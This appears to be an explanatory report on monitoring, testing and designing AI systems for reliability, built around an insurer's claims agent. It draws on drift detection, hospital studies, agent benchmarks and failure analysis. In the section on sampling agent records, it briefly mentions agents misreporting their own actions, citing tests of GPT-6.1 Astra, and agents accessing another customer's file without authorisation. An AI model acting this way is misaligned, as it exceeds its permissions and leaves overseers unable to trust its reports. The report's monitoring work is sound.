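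Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how Gary Lorden fixed a minimum average time to a false alarm and then looked for the smallest worst-case delay. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) notes that CUSUM is the best method by that standard. Others prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm, which often means a longer delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026). The right balance depends on the consequences of false alarms and delays. If an investigation takes an afternoon and each wrong decision leaves a family without money for repairs, the insurer should accept more false alarms.

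### Test cases on a schedule

Staff can't easily tell from an audit whether the system or the claims have changed. To find out, the insurer can run the same 200 test claims through the system every night. If the answers change more than usual, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while the audit finds more errors, the cause is probably a new kind of claim or a new rule. Staff have to update the expected answers whenever the policies change, and add new kinds of claim to the test set as they appear.

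Scheduled tests matter most when the insurer rents its model from another company. The provider can change the model, its settings or its servers without telling anyone. When Anthropic had server problems in 2025, customers could not see the cause from outside. But running a full benchmark frequently can be expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A large insurer could afford such tests, but they would be too expensive for a volunteer who wants to monitor hundreds of models.

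Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team averages them over many replies and compares the averages from two periods. To judge whether a difference could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

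In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. Overall, the method was also slightly better at telling changed models from unchanged ones (an AUC of 92% against 88%), though that difference is within the margin of error.

The researchers then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public parameters, which users might expect to be stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so none of the changes has been confirmed. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens. The method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of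 the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied, much as "Queens" and "New York City" were in Horace He's experiment. At temperature zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent each service up to five such prompts, three times each per day. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt match by chance on a quarter of days, but this happens for all five prompts on only about one day in 1,000.

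They found usable prompts for 53 of 93 services and watched these for 23 days. Eight services changed and stayed changed for at least four days. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. A customer who missed the notice would have been using a new model without knowing it.

*You've Changed* (2025) instead compares larger samples of a model's writing from different dates, and suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories. None of these methods shows whether a change did any harm. A new chip could trigger an alarm without changing any insurance decision. The insurer should use a cheap detector to decide when to run the 200 test claims, but still run them regularly in case the detector misses something.

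### Sampling what agents did

An agent can give the right answer after doing something it should not have, such as reading another customer's file. The insurer therefore needs a record of each action, including the tool used, the values sent, the result, the system version and any approval. The agent's own summary isn't enough, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

Such records are often scattered. One claim may leave records with the model's provider, with the payment company and in the insurer's database. A shared reference number would let a reviewer link them, but Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for agents are not yet standard. Detailed records also raise privacy problems, since the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who it was working for.

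A program can check every record for faults that are easy to define, such as two identical payments. People have to look for other faults in a sample of records, and small samples often miss rare ones. If an agent does something unauthorised in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 200 records has an 18% chance of including at least one of those tasks. A sample of about 3,000 records raises that chance to 95%.

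Reading a larger share of the risky records makes sense, provided the insurer corrects for this when it estimates the overall fault rate. Suppose that out of 10,000 tasks, reviewers read all 100 that involved large payments and find ten faults. They also read 100 of the other 9,900 and find one. They have found 11 faults in 200 records, or 5.5%, but they read only 1 in 99 of the second group, so the one fault there represents about 99. The estimated total is 109 faults in 10,000 tasks, or about 1.1%. This estimate is rough because 99 of the 109 faults are extrapolated from a single case.

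### Evidence from hospitals

Some hospitals have published detailed accounts of their monitoring, but many still do not monitor their AI tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024.

Monitoring has most clearly succeeded in catching faults in the systems around the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it built for its radiology department, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly count showed that two had stopped running completely. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic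 retired it because a replacement already existed. Before the clinic monitored its algorithms widely, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

A third fault took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure looked different. At the 2024 annual review, the team compared all the failures and found that most involved a new type of scanner, which often produced very large images with thin slices. The algorithm could run for over an hour on these images before failing. When it worked, staff finished a case in 19 minutes, compared with 44 minutes without it. The team stopped sending the large images to the algorithm and began developing a new model. These cases are good evidence that simple counts reveal broken systems, but the study did not measure whether the algorithms that kept running had become less accurate.

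An alarm can also correctly flag a change that has little effect on a model's output. In mid-2023 Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a shift in the values of one blood test used in a model of hospitalisation risk. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that researchers reran the model with and without a correction, and that a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the final score. This suggests that the shift in the blood test had little effect.

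Kopanitsa's study offers stronger evidence of real deterioration. Its four systems ran for 18 to 24 months with no change to the models or their thresholds. Besides AUC, the study measured calibration, which is how well a model's predicted risks match the observed rates. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC before release | AUC in months 1–6 | AUC later | Slope before release | Slope in months 1–6 | Slope later |
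|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 82% | 81% | 78% | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 80% | 79% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in clinics | 84% | 83% | 82% | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 86% | 83% | 79% | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration was clearly worse within six months, while AUC had hardly changed. A model can rank patients correctly and still get their risks wrong. If it predicts risks of 20% and 40% for two groups whose real risks are 10% and 20%, the order is right, but a hospital that acts on every risk above 15% will treat too many people. In system D, by contrast, AUC fell noticeably from the start.

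Kopanitsa also found that missing inputs and late data tended to appear before or alongside the decline, and were much more closely associated with it than changes in patients' age or sex were. In A and B the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count these gaps without waiting for outcomes. But the study used old records from one organisation, so it doesn't show that staff would have responded to the warnings in time. The missing data may also have been a symptom of some other change on the wards.

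### Whether retraining helps

Retraining on recent cases has improved results in several studies, but these mostly replay old records instead of testing live systems. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of predictions about which children would need a hospital bed. The AUC of an unchanged model fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024, and its error in forecasting beds roughly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC was still 83.8% in 2024, and the bed forecasts became slightly more accurate. Monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly. Hospitals can retrain this often because they know within hours whether a child was admitted, but an insurer can't if it has to wait months for appeals.

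*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of a similar task. Without retraining, the model's AUC averaged 87.5%, slightly higher than the 86.0% on its training data, so a hospital that watched only AUC would have seen no problem. Yet the average daily error in its bed forecasts rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is optimistic because it comes from the data used to build the model, but an error of seven beds a day matters to a hospital. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC to 89.3%, and retraining every three months brought no further gain.

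A hospital could also retrain a model only when it detects a shift in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The detector did not require data on which patients had died. It found no overall difference between patients before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, but when it examined 14 days at a time, it flagged April 2020, during the first wave. An upgrade to an important heart test did not trigger it.

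Retraining the model after an alarm worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. The study reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, although it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main patient groups the study describes. The researchers also tried many settings and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate a method's benefit. They found that training for too long made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

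It is unclear how many deployed models need retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset deteriorated over time, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will deteriorate. The paper advises finding the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain. For example, retraining would not have helped an algorithm at the Mayo Clinic that had stopped receiving scans.

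## Measuring reliability and proving a failure rate

Monitoring can show that a system is getting worse, but not whether it was good enough to begin with. To judge that, the insurer needs a failure rate, the period or amount of use it applies to, and enough evidence to support it. Reliability engineers have standard formulas for this, but AI systems often don't meet their assumptions.

The simplest formula applies when failures arrive at a constant average rate, λ. The probability that a system runs for a time t without failing is then

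R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose the insurer's connection to its payment provider fails once every 200 hours on average, so λ = 0.005 per hour. The chance of no failures is exp(−0.005 × 24) ≈ 0.89 over a day and exp(−0.005 × 720) ≈ 0.03 over a 30-day month.

A constant failure rate means that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how long the system has run. After 1,000 hours without trouble, the connection is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. This assumption is reasonable for random network faults, but it poorly describes a new release, whose most common faults appear in the first few days, or a model whose failures increase as customers and policies change. Engineers can model a changing failure rate with the Weibull formula, R(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and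 rises if k is above 1.

AI failures are often better counted per unit of use than per unit of time. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring this use, called exposure, in miles, task-hours or tool calls, and note that companies rarely record it. If the insurer's agent makes 40 wrong payments out of 8,000 in March and 60 out of 15,000 in April, its failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, even though it makes more wrong payments in April.

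The same arithmetic shows how quickly small risks build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, an agent can fail on only about 1 step in 5,000. If an agent fails on 1% of steps but repairs half of those failures, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 to 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. An agent that builds on its mistakes, for example by relying on a wrong note it wrote earlier, does worse than this formula predicts.

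### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

Three agents can each succeed 75% of the time on average and still behave very differently when they repeat the same tasks:

| Agent | All four runs succeed | At least one of four succeeds | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 0.316 | 0.996 | 0.25 |
| B: always succeeds on half the tasks, and half the time on the rest | 0.531 | 0.969 | 0.5 |
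| C: always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks, never on the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

For agent A, the chance that all four runs of a task succeed is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316. For agent B it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.531.

The last column uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A gets (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25 on every task. Agent B gets 1 on half its tasks and 0 on the others.

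The best agent depends on the job. A programmer who can easily check results and try again would choose A, which almost always succeeds at least once in four attempts. An insurer that acts on the first answer would prefer C, because the insurer can learn which quarter of claims to send to staff.

The score is somewhat too high when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and even a 3–2 split scores 0.04. Averaged over all possible splits, the task scores 0.2. Comparisons between models with the same number of runs are still useful.

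### The Princeton study of agents

Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. They presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing every time? | Run each task five times, then compare outcomes, actions and costs |
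| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Inject faults, change data formats and reword the instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have GPT-4o examine the record of its actions |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, supplied the 26 airline tasks without known errors. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated real users, with typing errors and abbreviations. Changes to the data were equally superficial, such as writing a flight time of 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

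Predictability needs more than one measure. Suppose three agents each decide 100 claims and get 80 right:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% on every claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| E | 95% on 80 claims (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| F | 99% on every claim | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so F's overconfidence lowers its score by 0.19. Discrimination is the AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rises with both better calibration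 and better discrimination. D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the insurer choose which claims to check. With E, the insurer can send 20 claims to staff, leaving only 4 wrong decisions among the other 80.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a very small one on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues calculated overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They reported safety separately because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

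Consistency remained low, and agents often failed on some runs of a task they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, although the newest models were modestly better. Nearly all the models coped well with injected faults, which Rabanser and colleagues found surprising in comparison. One reason may be that the fault test was easy. It injected a fault into 20% of calls to tools, but in the published outline of the program, the test software itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the real program worked this way,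 an agent met an unresolved fault on only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of its calls.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. An insurer using a model with good calibration but poor discrimination might know that about 10% of the model's decisions are wrong without knowing which ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would matter a great deal to an insurer.

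The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one agent framework for each, and relies on an AI judge for safety. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 8 points, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. Outside readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later ones may behave differently.

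None of the twelve measures is the probability that an agent will work without failure for a stated period. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and explain that general-purpose agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of tasks. The insurer is in a better position because it knows what claims it receives and can define a wrong decision.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

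Two imperfect models can be equally accurate and still differ in ways that matter, as agents A and C do. Some people argue that reliability needs no separate study because better models will bring it anyway. They point out that a model that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent and can safely be certain of every answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

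The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. At 75% accuracy, the consistency score can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. At 99% accuracy, it can't fall below (2 × 0.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.96, so it adds little information. But the insurer, whose system is that accurate, still needs to know whether the system's wrong decisions are small underpayments or refused cancer claims, and whether they were made with low confidence.

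Consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests the same five slogans every time isn't much help with brainstorming, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out measures that don't suit the task. They also argue that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

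### Time horizons at different success rates

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how their success rates fall as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, but it can't necessarily work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figures may not apply to insurance claims.

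A company usually needs a success rate far above 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially, and its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The horizon for a success rate p is then ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon:

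- 80% success: 0.32 times as long
- 90%: about a seventh
- 99%: about 1/69

At the time, the formula fitted METR's data reasonably well. Later models have moved further from it.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the rate is constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
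| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon is only 0.09 times its 50% horizon, less than a third of the ratio that a constant failure rate predicts. Some of the gap could be chance, since METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. With a constant rate, even the lower end of that interval implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, longer than the estimated 27 minutes, but that estimate is uncertain too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant rate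 predicts about three times.

Mythos Preview is harder to judge. METR added it in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% figure comes from a weak source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If that figure is correct, the model's ratio is at most 0.19.

The tasks and the analysis also affect the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that results are more sensitive to modelling assumptions when models solve most of the tasks.

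Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull formula to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. This seemed to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his hypothesis of a constant failure rate.

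At high success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of formula. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, and Ord notes that the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

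### Whether agents fail less as they go on

A falling failure-rate curve can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks, and on the rest it fails at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 minutes. Its overall success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62.5% on 20-minute tasks and 53% on 40-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 75% at 10 minutes would imply 56% at 20 and 32% at 40. The agent seems to get more dependable as it works, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

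A model's reliability can vary widely between real tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't separate the two explanations, and proposes using repeated runs instead. In the example above, the chance of succeeding twice on a 10-minute task is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5² = 62.5%, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a 20-minute task. A constant failure rate predicts this match even when tasks vary in difficulty. If agents became less likely to fail as they went on, one 20-minute run would succeed more often than two 10-minute runs would both succeed, and less often if they became more likely to fail.

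In METR's public data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older dataset, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, the result depended on which tasks were included. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

The analysis assumes that a 40-minute task is like a 20-minute task that goes on for longer, which these data can't test because no task appears at two lengths. Longer tasks may instead be harder for AI in ways that the time humans take doesn't reflect. The paper is also a preprint by one author, who used AI tools for much of the mathematics. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as they work, and Hamilton himself warned against reading too much into limited data.

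Repeated runs also give a more practical figure, the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, it would be about 50 minutes. But converting these curves can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To do that, the insurer has to test its own system on enough of its own cases.

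### Proving a low failure rate

Suppose the insurer tests n claims and finds no wrong decisions. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the insurer needs enough claims to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Claims needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
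| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An approximation is 3 ÷ p. The 95% refers to the test, meaning that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10 wrong decisions in every 10,000 claims.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 2,995 correct decisions in a row. At a rate of about 0.01%, the chance of passing rises to 74%. The insurer can instead test about 4,740 claims and allow one failure, which gives the same protection and raises the 0.05% system's chance of passing to about 31%. The insurer must choose the rule before testing starts. If it tests five versions that each have a true rate of 0.1% and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

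Like the monthly audits, the calculation assumes randomly chosen claims, independent failures and checkers who miss nothing. Each assumption can go wrong:

- If checkers notice only 80% of wrong decisions, 2,995 apparent successes rule out a rate of 0.125%, not 0.1%.
- If 4% of the claims are for floods, the test includes only about 120 of them, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 2.5% on floods.
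- Running 599 claims five times each gives 2,995 results. If the system makes the same decision every time, those results are worth no more than 599 claims, and rule out a rate of 0.5%.

Pan and colleagues point out that failures in real use also tend to come in clusters. One broker's new form could cause 30 wrong decisions in a day, and a test that happened to leave out that broker would find none of them.

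This kind of testing cannot practically prove very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues give aviation's target for catastrophic failures as less than one per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. Butler and Finelli described this difficulty for life-critical software.

### Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation

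Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They started from the death rate on US roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive

−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take about 12.5 years.

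Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars takes more driving than ruling out a high one. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rate with far less driving. A low rate of minor crashes is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that deaths are rare, because the two can have different causes. A car might almost never scrape a parked vehicle and still fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road.

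### When the system changes

A fleet would receive many software updates during those 12.5 years. Strictly, miles driven by one version are evidence about that version only. The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its staff check 200 claims a month, they need 15 months to reach 2,995. If the insurer changes the prompt every month, it can prove at best that each version's failure rate is below about 1.5%, which doesn't help when the normal rate is 1%.

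A repair has the same effect. If the system fails on claim 1,800 and a developer fixes the fault, the insurer can't carry on from claim 1,801. The first 1,799 results belong to the old version, and the repair could have broken something else.

Starting again after every change takes a lot of work and isn't always necessary. The insurer can run the old and new versions on the same claims and count how often their decisions differ, without knowing the right answers. Suppose it has already shown with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate is below 0.1%, and the two versions then agree on all of 2,995 recent claims. This shows, also with 95% confidence, that they disagree on less than 0.1% of claims. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is below 0.2%. The confidence in this result is 90%, because each of the two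 steps has a 5% chance of being mistaken. If the versions disagree on a few claims, staff can examine those closely.

This shortcut works only if customers and policies have stayed the same. Two versions that agree perfectly will both be wrong about a policy that changed last week. The allowance for error also grows with every update, so after ten comparisons the insurer could claim only that the failure rate is below 1.1%, and with much less confidence. The insurer would eventually need a new test with checked answers.

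Agents that learn from their own work make the problem worse, because they change without a release. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change such an agent keeps as a new version and testing it again. An agent that writes itself a note after each claim would go through thousands of versions a month. The insurer could instead let the agent collect notes but not use them until someone has tested them as a batch, though the agent would then learn more slowly.

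## Designing the system so that failures do less harm

No practical amount of testing can rule out every rare failure, so the insurer also has to plan for when one occurs. Mishra and colleagues use "reliability" for preventing failures before release and "resilience" for coping with them afterwards. Resilience also needs early planning, because the insurer can return to an old version only if it has kept one.

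### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of listing how a system could fail before it does. A team whose members know different parts of the work goes through these steps:

1. Map the process and write down what each step should do.
2. For each step, list the ways it could fail, called failure modes, with their causes and effects.
3. Note what would reveal each failure and what could prevent it or limit its effects.
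4. Score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection. A detection score of 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect.
5. Give someone the job of reducing the worst risks by a set date, check that the changes work, and score again.

Three rows for the claims system might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection signal | Control |
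|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a claim twice | A payment request times out and the agent repeats it | The insurer has to recover the money | Two payments with one claim number | The payment system rejects a repeated reference number |
| The model refuses a valid claim | The document store still holds last year's policy wording | The customer can't afford repairs | The date of the wording doesn't match the policy | Claims with mismatched dates go to staff |
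| An urgent medical claim waits for days | A flood of referrals fills the staff's queue | Treatment comes too late | The age of the oldest urgent claim | Urgent claims have their own queue and alarm |

The traditional next step is to multiply the three scores into a risk priority number, and to deal with the highest numbers first.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
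| Double payment | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Outdated wording | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Delayed urgent claim | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The double payment and the delayed treatment get the same number, even though the delayed treatment could kill someone and the double payment only loses money. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar example from manufacturing, in which a defect that can kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) ties with a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) at 240. The older method had a partial safeguard, since any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention regardless of the product of its three ratings.

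Another article in Quality Digest adds a mathematical objection. The scores are ranks, so they show order but not the size of the differences. If an occurrence score of 4 means once in 1,000 claims and a score of 2 means once in 100,000, the second failure is a hundred times rarer, but the lower score only halves the product.

In June 2019 the US and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its combination of scores to find how urgently it should act, with severity counting most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) also introduced the method. The tables avoid the false arithmetic of multiplying the scores, but the scores are still people's guesses.

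Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels. The first is a single component, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction. The second is the agent's working loop, such as when the agent relies on an outdated memory or retries without end. The third is conduct, such as an action nobody authorised, and the fourth is the network of agents and its governance, where details can get lost between agents. A failure can involve several levels. The insurer's double payment starts as a time-out in a component and gets worse in the loop, because the agent repeats the request without checking whether the first one worked.

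Their table gives causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode, but no scores. Elsewhere they suggest measuring risk with real quantities instead of ranks, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They warn that this average is hard to estimate because most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If nine faults cost £100 each and the tenth costs £50,000, the average is £5,090, but an insurer that has seen only the first nine would estimate £100. None of their case studies tests whether the table helps a team find failures it would otherwise miss.

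### Unsafe interactions between working parts

FMEA starts from parts or steps that fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work, also looks for harm that arises when every part does what its designers intended. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. It then draws which parts control which others, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, such as making a payment, it asks how the action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

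| Unsafe control action | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The agent doesn't alert staff to an urgent claim |
| The action is wrong | The agent pays for damage the policy excludes |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the fraud check finishes |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps paying for a hire car after the repair |

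Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the payment system is allowed 30 seconds to confirm a payment, and the agent is designed to try again after 20. Both meet their specifications, but together they will pay some customers twice.

Google's engineers describe a case in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. One of Google's programs reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was much too low, and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene. But it sent no notification of the pending change, and the new quota caused a significant outage when it took effect.

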